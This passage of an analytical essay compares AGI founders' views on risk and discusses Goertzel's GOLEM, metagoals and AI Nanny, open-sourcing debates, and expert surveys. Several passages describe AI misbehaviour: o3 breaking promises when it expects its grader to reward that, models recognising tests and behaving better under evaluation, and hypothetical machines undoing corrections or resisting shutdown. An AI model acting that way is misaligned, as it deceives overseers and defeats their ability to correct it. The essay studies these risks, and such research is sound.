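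The researchers would then count how often the version with the Judge closed the door when the order would replace its task, and how often it did so when the order would only repeat the task. They would also need a comparison with an ordinary obstacle, such as a dog that steals the cup. If the machine shut out the dog but let in the new order, that would be good evidence for Hawkins. If it shut out both, Byrnes would be right that a planner can learn to avoid instructions without anyone designing it to. If it shut out neither, it would be too poor a planner for the test to mean anything.

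The version without rewards would test whether designers need a Judge. Researchers could give both versions puzzles that take many steps and see which could solve them. Byrnes predicts that the version without rewards would do badly. If it did as well as the other, designers could build a capable machine without a Judge, as the *AI and Ethics* paper recommends.

To look for drift, the researchers could let the machine learn that keys open the cupboard where the cup is, then leave the cupboard open permanently. If the machine kept collecting keys after the Judge stopped rewarding it, it would have acquired a very small goal of its own. Watching its behaviour is probably the best test, because Byrnes expects its model of the world to contain millions of unlabelled entries that keep changing as it learns. The researchers would have to repeat these tests as the machine improved, because a machine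 that can't foresee a new order this year might be able to next year.

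## Would experiment, teaching and openness make AGI safe?

Ben Goertzel has long argued that people should learn to make AGI safe by building weak systems and studying them. In his 2010 essay disputing the Singularity Institute's fears, he proposed starting with artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study the machines' ethics as well as their abilities and work towards a theory of both. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build a machine to watch over everyone.

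Goertzel included a pause among his options in 2010, but he opposed the one that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. He could say that nobody had yet found evidence to justify it. But his plan doesn't specify what evidence would justify a pause, so a developer who wanted to continue could always say the same.

### Values learned from a teacher

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that no method can guarantee a friendly AGI, but developers can improve the odds. Joel Pitt worked with Goertzel at Novamente, and they planned to let people teach OpenCog through characters in a video game. A human player would praise or reproach the character and explain why. The character would also watch how its teacher treated others, so the teacher would have to behave well too. It would learn to share before anyone taught it about the nature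 of justice.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted the machine to learn ethics in several forms, as people do. A person can remember a similar case, act from habit, feel something of another's distress or reason from a principle. Each form can correct the others. For example, if an action that followed from a principle closely resembled a remembered act of cruelty, the machine would have a reason to doubt the principle.

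Goertzel later turned this hope into a Value Learning Thesis, in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016). It holds that an AGI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it interactively while its intelligence grows towards the human level. But it is hard to tell whether the values are genuine. Goertzel and Pitt planned to give OpenCog an initial tendency to seek its teacher's approval, and a system that seeks approval will behave well in front of its teacher whatever else it has learned. The late version of OpenAI's o3 behaved in roughly this way, keeping or breaking a promise depending on what it expected its grader to reward. Children seek approval too, and most of them grow up to behave decently when nobody is looking, but they probably have social instincts to build on.

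In a companion Value Evolution Thesis, Goertzel expects that a machine that begins with human-like values and then modifies itself will end up with roughly the values people would have if they gradually enhanced their own intelligence. This offers limited reassurance, because nobody knows what those people would value or how they would treat anyone who had stayed the same.

Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with AGI risk and judged value learning and human-like architectures the most promising in the long term. Goertzel and Pitt were wary of copying human motivation because people with great power often abuse it. They preferred to give OpenCog explicit top-level goals and let it derive others from them. This makes its goals easier to inspect, but its designers again face the problem of writing the top-level goals correctly.

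### GOLEM, a machine that rewrites itself and keeps its goals

Teaching shapes a machine's first values, but the machine might lose them when it rewrites its own code. Goertzel (2014) designed GOLEM to prevent this, and gave what he called an informal but careful argument that a machine built this way could become radically more intelligent and still keep its original goals.

GOLEM separates the program that acts in the world from the machinery that chooses that program. A Searcher proposes replacement programs. For each candidate *P*, a Predictor estimates the probability that running it would lead to each possible future world *W*, and a Goal Evaluator gives each world a score *G*(*W*). A Metaprogram then installs the candidate with the highest expected score:

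$$\text{score}(P)=\sum_{W}\Pr(W\mid P)\,G(W)$$

This is Omohundro's formula for expected utility, except that the machine is choosing its next mind instead of its next action. Suppose the goal is human health. One candidate would discover new medicines and lead to a world that scores 80. Another is far more intelligent but would spend its time on chess and lead to a world that scores 10. GOLEM installs the first because it scores every successor against the present goal. Goertzel calls this property steadfastness.

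GOLEM depends on its Predictor. A component called the Tester checks how well each new Predictor would have forecast the machine's stored history. But that history contains no superhuman machines until GOLEM becomes one, so the Tester has little relevant evidence at the stage when a mistake would matter most. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a long description of Goertzel's current system, adds trials before each replacement and the option of restoring the old program. Restoring it works only if someone notices the problem before the new program does something irreversible.

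Goertzel has called GOLEM "horribly computationally inefficient". There are about 10³⁰ possible programs 100 bits long, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. A well-designed Searcher would skip nearly all of them, but a program able to run an AGI would be far longer than 100 bits. GOLEM would also have to predict what each serious candidate would do to the world.

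Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, distinguished a fixed GOLEM, whose Goal Evaluator, Tester and Metaprogram never change, from an adaptive one that can change any part of itself. The fixed version is easier to prove safe, but it would also preserve a badly chosen goal. Goertzel thought it peculiar to constrain an advanced mind forever with rules made by much less advanced ones. The adaptive version could correct its goals or lose them, and *OpenCog Hyperon* says that how goals evolve in such a system is "not at all well understood".

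### Goals that repair themselves

Goertzel has since come to doubt that fixed parts would work. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel 2024), he writes that neither unchangeable code nor guardrails will constrain an AGI at or above the human level, because its flexible parts would learn to work around the rigid ones, or it might persuade or bribe somebody to change them. Byrnes reached much the same conclusion about safeguards against copying.

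Goertzel's alternative is a metagoal, a goal about how the machine's other goals may change. One kind draws on the contraction mapping theorem. Let *F* be one round of self-modification, and let *d* measure the distance between two possible states of the machine, *x* and *y*. Suppose that for some number *c* smaller than 1, every such pair satisfies

$$d(F(x),F(y))\le c\,d(x,y)$$

Then repeated rounds bring the machine ever closer to a single state that further rounds leave unchanged. If *c* is 0.5 and the machine starts 8 units away, it will be at most 4 units away after one round, 2 after the next and 1 after that. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the final state is good or that a real machine would meet the condition. The metagoal is supposed to push the machine towards meeting it. Goertzel presents the mathematics as a sketch.

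Goertzel's *Goals That Grow Back* (2026) extends the idea from changes a machine chooses to damage done to it. He asks what would happen if someone deleted the sentence that states a machine's goal. A language model with a goal in its prompt would stop pursuing it. A person who lost the explicit idea of honesty would still have the habits and memories that went with it, and would probably recover the idea from them. Goertzel says that a machine possesses a goal only if the goal would grow back in this way.

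He argues that drift stays limited as long as repair outpaces damage. In a simple version, *D* is the machine's distance from its goal, repair multiplies that distance by *c*, and each new change adds an amount *δ*:

$$D_{n+1}=c\,D_n+\delta$$

With *c* = 0.5 and *δ* = 1, a machine that starts at its goal never gets more than 2 units away, however many changes it makes. Without repair, *c* = 1, and a thousand small changes could take it 1,000 units away, even though each one looked harmless.

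Researchers could test this today. Goertzel suggests copying an agent into a sandbox, deleting its goal and some of the memories that support it, and timing the recovery. The results should predict how the agent will cope with kinds of damage left out of the test. This improves on his earlier appeals to intuition because the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

A reader of the essay pointed out that the measure registers any movement away from the present goal, whether it comes from damage or from a justified correction. This is a serious problem because a machine that firmly held a bad goal could treat its makers' correction as damage and undo it. Goertzel would need a way for the machine to recognise a legitimate correction.

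Goertzel already has agents to experiment on. His *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes how one of them, Max, read a mathematical paper on honesty, compared it with its own past behaviour and modified itself accordingly. That is encouraging, but an agent's own account is poor evidence of its honesty. A better test would compare Max's behaviour before and after the change in situations where lying would have benefited it and it had no reason to think anyone was checking.

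### The AI Nanny

Studying early machines takes time, and Goertzel worried that people might destroy themselves first. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) reluctantly suggested gaining that time by building an AI Nanny, an AGI with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a huge force of robots. It would prevent the development of dangerous technologies, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its makers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly increasing its intelligence and against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

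Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that people are getting worse at keeping watch over it. He thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that stayed friendly while it rewrote itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, they thought programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI.

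Goertzel is right that the Nanny avoids one very hard problem, since it wouldn't redesign itself radically, but it would still face the others. To respect the majority's wishes, for example, it would have to work out what people would think of a plan if they understood it, and avoid talking them into approving it. Goertzel calls the Nanny's intelligence only mildly superhuman, but he also suggests it might be as far above us as we are above apes, in which case we couldn't supervise it.

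Goertzel dismissed Omohundro's drives because he thought they apply mainly to machines competing with equals, and the Nanny would have none. But Omohundro's chess robot had no rivals either, and it still resisted its owner. A Nanny with orders to keep control for 200 years would have the same reason to resist being switched off. Its designers would want it to resist terrorists but yield to people who had found a mistake in its goals, so it would have to tell the two apart. Goertzel did include an instruction to listen to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals, but he admitted that it might misread that instruction too.

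### Spreading control

The Nanny would have more power than any government in history, whereas Goertzel's other main proposal is to spread power out. In 2012 he and Pitt favoured open-source development, because outsiders can find mistakes in public code and because they distrusted any elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone. They also doubted that secrecy would keep AGI from bad people, since a member of the elite could defect or an outsider could seize the project by force.

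By 2021 Goertzel had decided that open code was not enough. He reasoned that an AGI will learn most of what it knows from data and experience, so a company could publish its code and still keep control by withholding the data. He feared that companies and armies would build obedient systems for what he called "selling, killing, spying and gambling", and that obedience would stop those systems from developing mature ethics of their own. SingularityNET is based on the hypothesis that AGIs are more likely to develop such ethics under democratic, decentralised control.

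The technical plan is to spread Hyperon's memory over many computers with different owners, and to have AI programs exchange descriptions of their abilities and arrange to work together. The ASI Alliance has released an early version, Hyperon Alpha 1, and a test network for developers. It also describes the Deep Funding programme as a source of decentralised funding and governance.

Decentralisation would make it harder for one dictator or company to command an AGI, but also harder for anyone to switch it off. If a thousand owners each ran part of the system and 900 wanted to stop, the other 100 might be able to keep it running. Spreading out the computers also wouldn't guarantee democratic control, because the rich would still be in charge if votes went with money or tokens.

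The hypothesis about ethics is more doubtful. A system with many owners would meet a wider range of people than a corporate one would, including some who try to corrupt it. Researchers could test Goertzel's claim by training copies of the same agent under one owner and under many, then comparing how each treats people who can do nothing for it.

### Why the Thousand Brains Project shares its work

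Viviane Clay, who runs the Thousand Brains Project, reached a similar conclusion about openness without relying on machines to become ethical. Forum member ash had raised concerns about the project's long-term goals, and Clay answered in *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, a thread about the project's software, Monty.

Clay thinks it is unrealistic to expect one well-meaning group to keep a technology as powerful as Monty might become to itself. People who want to do harm will find ways to get it, so the project lets everyone use and understand it. It publishes the training data as well as the code, so outsiders can reproduce the results and look for faults. Monty is also fairly easy to inspect, because people can see how it reaches a conclusion. The project publishes its research meetings well before the software can do what is discussed in them, which gives safety researchers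 and policymakers a head start.

Her other concern is concentrated control. Numenta has pledged not to assert its patents on the work behind Monty, and the project will put its new patents under the same pledge. The project still files patents because they can protect Monty's users from legal attack. Clay also points out that more people can afford to run Monty because it doesn't need the enormous computing budgets of language models.

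Ash replied that people had heard this reasoning many times, and that face recognition and open language models had mostly benefited those with the most resources. Voice cloning had helped criminals, and image generators had ended artists' careers. Ash expected robotics to be worse because hardly anyone can get access to a production line, whereas anyone can rent a powerful server by the hour, so free robot software would benefit existing factory owners most.

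Clay agreed that openness doesn't solve every problem and that many uses of Monty would need hardware most people can't get. But she thought someone would build intelligent machines anyway, since every brain is a blueprint for one, and that her project was trying to do so as safely and transparently as possible. She also thought there was still time to adapt, because Monty was nowhere near taking anyone's job.

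Another member described running an open-source video game mod that more than a hundred communities had altered, some for the worse. He had persuaded most of them to accept his fixes by releasing them together with new features. Ash answered that the stakes were too different, and that nobody could tell Linux to build a swarm of armed drones.

Openness also creates a problem for Hawkins's own argument that a machine has only the goals its designers add, because anyone who can download the machine can become one of its designers. His rule against self-replicating systems would then work only if every user accepted it, and the project would have no way to take Monty back from a user who ignored it.

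### Do weak systems give enough warning?

Clay's argument about a head start and Goertzel's argument about toddlers both rely on the assumptions that dangerous abilities will arrive gradually and that what people learn from weak systems will still be true of strong ones.

AI abilities have so far grown fairly smoothly, though very fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared how long software tasks took skilled people with how often AI models completed them. The length of tasks that models could complete half the time, measured by how long people needed, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR, the research group that did the work, estimated this length at about an hour for a leading model from February 2025 and nearly five hours for one from that November, which is faster growth than the earlier trend.

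That supports Goertzel against anyone who expected no warning at all, but it leaves little time for his programme. If researchers took two years to study one generation of machines and agree on a theory, the tasks would become about 11 times longer in that time on the seven-month trend. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt wanted to avoid this problem by building AGI early, while slow computers would keep progress slow. That was a reasonable argument then, but much of the fast hardware they hoped to get ahead of now exists.

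Also, even if ability grows smoothly, lessons about how early versions behave may not carry over to later ones. In the o3 experiments, beliefs about the grader affected the late version's honesty far more than the early version's, so anyone who had studied only the early version would have badly underestimated the problem.

Testing becomes less reliable, too, if models can recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) reported that training cut o3's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4%. But the training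 also made the model more likely to remark that it was being tested, and models behaved better when they thought they were. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

Suppose, for example, that a model and its successor both misbehave 10% of the time when they don't suspect a test and never when they do. If the first model recognises 20% of tests, researchers will see it misbehave in 8% of them. If the successor recognises 90%, they will see it misbehave in 1%. The successor would appear eight times safer, even though it misbehaves just as often in real use.

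A toddler AGI couldn't deceive anyone in this way, so it is easy to study but a poor guide to a machine that could. Goertzel's sandbox tests are somewhat less vulnerable to deception, because researchers can inspect the agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Monty's readable workings would help for the same reason. Researchers found out through experiments that models recognise tests, so experiments can also show where testing falls short.

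Researchers could test whether lessons carry over by using each generation of machines to predict how the next will behave, and publishing the predictions before anyone trains it. They would check the predictions partly against records of real use, where the machine has fewer signs that it is being tested. If the errors stayed small over several generations, Goertzel would have good evidence that the lessons carry over. If the errors grew as the machines became more capable, people should stop relying on those lessons well before anyone built a superintelligence.

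### Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

The best recent evidence comes from open-weight language models, whose developers publish the numbers a model has learned so that anyone can run and alter it. Many of these developers do not publish the training data, so their models are less open than Monty.

Openness has clearly helped research. For example, because Olmo 3 is open, outsiders could check whether it shared o3's reward-seeking. Clay hopes for this sort of check, which outsiders usually can't run on a closed model.

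However, a developer can't recall an open model, and users can train away its refusals. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous this could make OpenAI's gpt-oss models before their release. They trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model, and in biology it added little to what other open models could already do.

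That was a responsible test, and it gave OpenAI a fair reason to release the model. But if every developer compares its model only with those already available, many small increases in capability can add up to a large one. Ten releases that each made an attacker 5% more capable would together make the attacker 63% more capable. Defenders also have very little time to prepare, since the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average.

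Developers may be able to make open models safer by not training them on dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models remained poor at the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and their other abilities didn't suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in their input. The method also suits language models better than Monty, which learns from its surroundings and could later learn whatever its makers had left out.

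Goertzel and Pitt noted in 2012 that terrorists make little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks. They thought this was because few people who join terrorist groups have the skill to turn published science into working technology. That was a good reason not to worry much about publishing ideas, but a weaker reason to publish a capable AI, which could supply the missing skill.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on the kind of danger. A tool that finds software flaws could favour defenders who act quickly, because a program's makers can send a fix to millions of computers. Defence against an engineered virus is slower, because a vaccine takes months to test and make, and the virus could spread in the meantime. Clay's argument is therefore stronger for software faults than for biology. For robots, ash's point about factories matters more, since a defender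 without hardware can't do much with free software.

Researchers could measure much of this. They could set a team of attackers against a team of defenders on copies of a company's network, and give an open model to both teams, one or neither. If attackers broke in less often when both teams had the model than when neither did, openness would have helped defenders in that setting. The trial should allow for the weeks that real companies take to install security fixes, because attackers can use a new model on the day it appears. For biology, researchers would have to use harmless stand-ins and measure how much a model helped novices compared with the internet alone.

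These trials would have to happen before a release, because nobody could act on a bad result afterwards. Monty is still weak, so Clay's team has time to decide which results would make them hold back a later version.

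## Did beliefs about intelligence shape beliefs about risk?

Jeff Hawkins thinks machines will be safe because intelligence has no goals, so his view of the danger seems to follow from his theory of the brain. If this were typical of the founders, those who shared a theory of intelligence should mostly agree about the risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has collected the broadest data on this. It has twice tried to list every AGI project in the world, and noted what each had said publicly about safety.

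### What AGI projects said about safety

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 AGI projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 in 2020, but most of the increase came from better searching. They also searched a company directory and a code-sharing site, and concluded that at least 70 projects had already been active in 2017.

The survey gave each project one of four labels. "Active" projects had dedicated efforts to make AGI safe, "moderate" ones acknowledged the problem but had no such efforts, "dismissive" ones argued that the concerns were mistaken, and "unspecified" ones had said nothing clear. The survey labelled a project active if it worked on safety, even if it also dismissed other people's fears. The table shows the labels for the founders' projects and the public statements behind them. Numenta appears in the survey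 as HTM, after hierarchical temporal memory, its technology at the time.

| Project | Route to AGI | Label in 2020 | Evidence for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numenta (HTM) | Copy the neocortex | Dismissive | Hawkins wrote that he saw no threat to humanity from machine intelligence |
| Vicarious | Learn from the brain, starting with vision | Active | Its website discussed safety at length |
| OpenCog | Combine many methods | Active | Its developers expected AGI to behave more ethically than any human |
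| SingularityNET | Connect many AI programs in a marketplace | Unspecified | None found |
| GoodAI | Teach skills gradually | Active | It reported having a safety team, led by Marek Havrda |
| NNAISENSE | Neural networks | Moderate | A co-founder proposed a safety project in 2016 |
| Susaro | Many weak constraints acting together | Active | Its website promised machines that could hardly become unfriendly |

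The two projects that took the brain as their guide have opposite labels, which counts against a simple link between founders' theories of intelligence and their attitudes to risk. But the labels are based on how much each project said about safety, which doesn't reliably show how worried its founder was. Richard Loosemore called the doomsday stories "extremely implausible", but his project, Susaro, is labelled active because he also promised safe machines. Hawkins expected his machines to be safe too, yet his project is labelled dismissive. The statement behind OpenCog's label is, if anything, more optimistic than Hawkins's.

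OpenCog and SingularityNET have different labels, although Ben Goertzel led both and held the same beliefs. NNAISENSE's label is based on a 2016 proposal by Bas Steunebrink for research on the safety of AI that learns from experience, not on the views of his colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber. The 2017 survey listed the company as unspecified although the proposal already existed, so a label can also depend on what the researchers found.

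Vicarious's rating rose from moderate to active between the surveys, although its theory of intelligence had not changed. Its website promised "high standards of industrial safety", which could mean little more than protecting workers from robot arms.

Self-Aware Systems is not on the list, but Steve Omohundro appears as chief scientist of AIBrain, which wanted to build human-like AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues labelled AIBrain "unspecified" because Omohundro had done his safety work elsewhere. The label is fair under their rules, but it means the data don't distinguish a company whose chief scientist helped write the argument that AI could cause catastrophe from one unaware of it.

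Of all 72 projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 18 active on safety, 12 moderate and 4 dismissive. The other 38 had said nothing clear. Of the 20 projects whose only stated aim was to benefit humanity, 11 were active or moderate, compared with 4 of the 11 that only wanted to advance knowledge. Many of the humanitarian projects were companies and most of the academic ones pursued knowledge, so Fitzgerald and colleagues describe one cluster of companies that want to help humanity and work on safety, and another of academics who pursue knowledge and do not work on safety.

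The difference between companies and universities is smaller than this suggests. Of the purely corporate projects, 19 of 42 (45%) were engaged with safety, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). One more engaged academic project would have put the universities slightly ahead. Counting only the active projects in the survey's appendix reverses the order, with 4 of the 13 academic projects (31%) and 9 of the 42 corporate ones (21%). All four dismissive projects were corporate. Companies may say more in public about how their machines will affect the world because they have customers and investors to persuade.

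The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They searched mainly in English, relied on public statements and had to interpret what they read. A project might also do safety work privately, or advertise safety work it barely does.

Of the four who dismissed the risk of AI catastrophe, only Hawkins gave a reason that was mainly about how intelligence works. He argued from a theory of the brain. The company Cerenaut thought talk of paperclip maximisers distracted people from harm that AI was already doing. Suzanne Gildert of Sanctuary AI, which builds human-like robots, thought more intelligence would be good for the world. Eray Özkural, who runs a project called Omega, called the fear of AGI a "schizophrenic delusion".

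### People who shared a theory

Comparing people who agreed about intelligence is a better test than relying on the labels. Dileep George helped develop Hawkins's theory of intelligence and co-founded Numenta with him. Hawkins dismissed the argument that AI could cause human extinction, but George signed the 2015 open letter supporting research on safe AI.

George may have largely agreed with Hawkins about extinction and still considered safety research worthwhile. The comparison therefore shows little more than that someone can hold a cortical theory of intelligence and publicly support safety work.

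Steven Byrnes is a much better comparison because he has explained where he disagrees with Hawkins. He accepts most of Hawkins's account of the brain but still fears the machine Hawkins wants to build. They disagree about what else a useful machine would need and how hard it would be to build that part safely. A theory of how the neocortex learns doesn't answer either question. Hawkins's theory therefore can't be the only reason he is calm about the risk, though his calm may still depend on it.

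Two brain-inspired projects that worked together also took different positions on safety. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a nonprofit in Tokyo, wanted to model AGI on the entire brain, and Fitzgerald and colleagues labelled it active on safety. It listed Cerenaut, one of the four dismissive companies, as a partner. The initiative thought the first AGI would be relatively safe if its form were similar to ours. Hawkins also thinks a brain-inspired machine will be safe, but for almost the opposite reason, that it will leave out the parts of the brain that give people their drives.

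The definition of intelligence that Shane Legg wrote with Marcus Hutter closely resembles the one in Goertzel's first book. Legg worked for Goertzel at Webmind around the time Eliezer Yudkowsky came to warn the staff about AGI. He then took his doctorate at IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Schmidhuber worked, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*.

In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind, and Goertzel published his essay against the Scary Idea. The following year, Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He said the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

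Goertzel could have agreed with nearly all of that. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, and his main complaint was that nobody had shown how likely this was. Legg also thought the odds were unknown, but he concluded that the danger belonged at the top of a list of risks, while Goertzel concluded that it didn't justify holding back. They differed mostly on what to do when nobody knows the odds, which a definition of intelligence can't settle.

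The founders' actions were also more alike than their words. Legg thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He also thought AGI might kill everyone, but he still set out to build it and recruited people to work on it. He told TIME that he often raised AGI and its risks with people to see how they reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers".

### Which arguments need the theory?

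The comparisons show that people can share a theory of intelligence and disagree about risk. A founder's own argument about risk might still depend on the theory, and we can check by seeing how much of the argument holds without it.

Of the founders, Hawkins relied most on his theory of intelligence to judge risk. If a machine could not learn without wanting things, he would have no reason to expect it to lack a will to survive. He could still warn about self-replication and argue against an intelligence explosion, because neither position depends on his theory of the neocortex.

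Hawkins's argument that AI is not inherently dangerous depends only on the division between the neocortex and the old brain, not on the Thousand Brains Theory. Numenta released that theory in 2018, four years after he made the claim at a conference.

Loosemore's case for safety also depends heavily on his view of the mind. He expects a machine to be safe because a very large number of weak constraints would outweigh one bad instruction. Without that premise, he would have only his question about why anyone would build a machine that ignored its programmers' objections. The question is good, but answering it would not show that machines will be benevolent.

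Omohundro meant his argument to apply to every self-improving system, however it was built. But his worry, like Hawkins's calm, came from a belief about intelligence. He thought a capable machine would come to choose consistently, as if it were maximising some quantity.

Goertzel's best argument, that nobody builds a mind at random, doesn't depend on his theory of intelligence. He needs his integrative approach mainly to claim that a real mind's goals will drift away from stupid ones. He came to prefer the idea of open-ended intelligence only after he had rejected the Scary Idea, so open-ended intelligence may have strengthened his optimism but can't have caused it.

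Goertzel has since changed his mind about something more important, the speed of takeoff, which he now expects to be faster. Other things being equal, this should have made him more worried, but he still wanted everyone to hurry. His wish to hurry therefore probably didn't depend on how fast he expected takeoff to be.

Hawkins similarly found a new reason to stay calm when language models arrived. He had thought a machine that resembled the neocortex would be harmless, and he now thought language models were harmless because they understood too little to be intelligent. Both reasons could be right, but it is a little suspicious that he reached the same conclusion about such different machines.

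Marek Rosa's concern about an AI race doesn't depend on how the competitors build their machines, so he didn't have to revise it when GoodAI moved from gradual learning to language models. Schmidhuber's views on risk depend partly on his views on intelligence. His work on curiosity explains why he expects machines to choose their own projects, but he expects them to leave for space because most of the energy and matter is there.

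Several other projects in the survey also drew reassurance from their theories of intelligence. New Sapience, a company that wanted to turn chatbots into thinking machines, said it had chosen a "fully deterministic" method because this was safer, and promised servants whose view of the world came directly from their makers. Loosemore, by contrast, thought the dangerous machines were those that followed explicit statements their makers had written. The team behind AERA, an Icelandic project, argued that its design principles would make safety easy to achieve.

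These founders can't all be right about why their machines would be safe. They may have studied their own designs more closely than anyone else, but people tend to judge a design generously after spending years on it. There is also a selection effect, because someone who thought a method was likely to kill everyone would be less likely to found a company to develop it.

Sometimes beliefs about risk came first and shaped the design. The Tokyo initiative seems to have favoured a brain-like design partly because it would be safer, and Goertzel says he designed Hyperon partly to make good behaviour more likely. In such cases a founder's theory of intelligence and view of the danger will match, even though the theory did not produce the view. There is no sign that Hawkins chose the neocortex for safety reasons. He wanted to understand the brain, and feeling reassured about risk was a by-product.

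### What surveys of experts add

There are too few founders to analyse statistically, so it helps to know whether beliefs about intelligence and risk go together among experts in general. Goertzel made an early attempt to find out. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference in a series he had helped to start. Most of them favoured an integrative approach over any single technique, as might be expected of people attending that conference.

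They agreed on much less about the future. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) reports that the median estimates of the 21 respondents gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A machine passes a Turing test if people talking to it can't tell that it isn't human. Baum and colleagues found that the respondents disagreed strongly about when the main milestones would come and in what order. The respondents also disagreed about whether it would be better for companies, open-source developers or the American military to build AGI.

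So people who broadly favoured combining methods still disagreed about what would follow. But 21 people are too few to tell whether those who favoured integration were more or less worried than the rest. AI Impacts also pointed out that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive.

For a more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Field defined AGI as AI that does science and engineering better than the best human scientists, and asked respondents to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of them.

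| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

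Field found two clusters of answers. People who expected AIs to be tools also tended to think that they could switch the AIs off and that others exaggerated the risks. People who expected AIs to develop drives of their own tended to take catastrophic risks more seriously. This is the best evidence that beliefs about what AI is go together with beliefs about risk. Hawkins's opinions would fit fairly well in the first cluster.

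Goertzel and Schmidhuber don't fit either cluster. Both expect machines with minds and purposes of their own, a belief that goes with concern in Field's data, yet both are optimistic. Their optimism depends on the belief that such machines will be kind to people or will be more interested in other things than in harming them. The survey had no statement about that belief.

The averages also suggest that the professions disagree less about Hawkins's main claim than about whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Safety researchers and academics differed by more than one and a half points on that question, but by only about half a point on whether AIs will be tools and by even less on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge. Many academics apparently expected machines to want to survive but still thought people could turn them off. However, only about ten people,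 or 9.3% of the sample, were safety researchers, and most of them had come through the same fellowship as Field.

Field's explanation is that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of the 111 respondents, about 23 people, knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Of those familiar with the idea, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. That difference amounts to roughly three of the 23 answering differently. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

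Even a stronger correlation would not show that knowledge causes concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. In an experiment within Field's survey, respondents read one of four texts chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings had no clear effect on opinions. This is some evidence against Field's explanation, but only about 22 people read each text, and a few minutes of reading does not make someone familiar with a subject.

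Unfamiliarity with the arguments for AI catastrophe explains the founders' views even less well. Goertzel and Loosemore knew those arguments well enough to write rebuttals. The explanation fits Hawkins a little better, because he seems to have missed the point of Stuart Russell's coffee robot example, but he too was more than slightly familiar with the case he rejected.

### Money, friends, timelines and temperament

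All the founders wanted to build advanced machines, and people don't like to hear that their work could be disastrous. This might explain why founders who feared AGI kept working on it, but not easily why they disagreed with one another, since they had similar interests. Field's results also make a purely commercial explanation less likely. People in industry were only slightly more likely than academics to think the risks are overstated, and were the least likely of the three groups to think safety work wastes time.

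One small pattern supports this. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that GoodAI and Vicarious both said explicitly that profit was not their goal, and the founders of these two companies were also the clearest supporters of work on safety. But a company can easily renounce profit on its website. Rosa was spending his own money, which gave him more freedom than most to pay for essays about AI races, while Vicarious had investors to satisfy.

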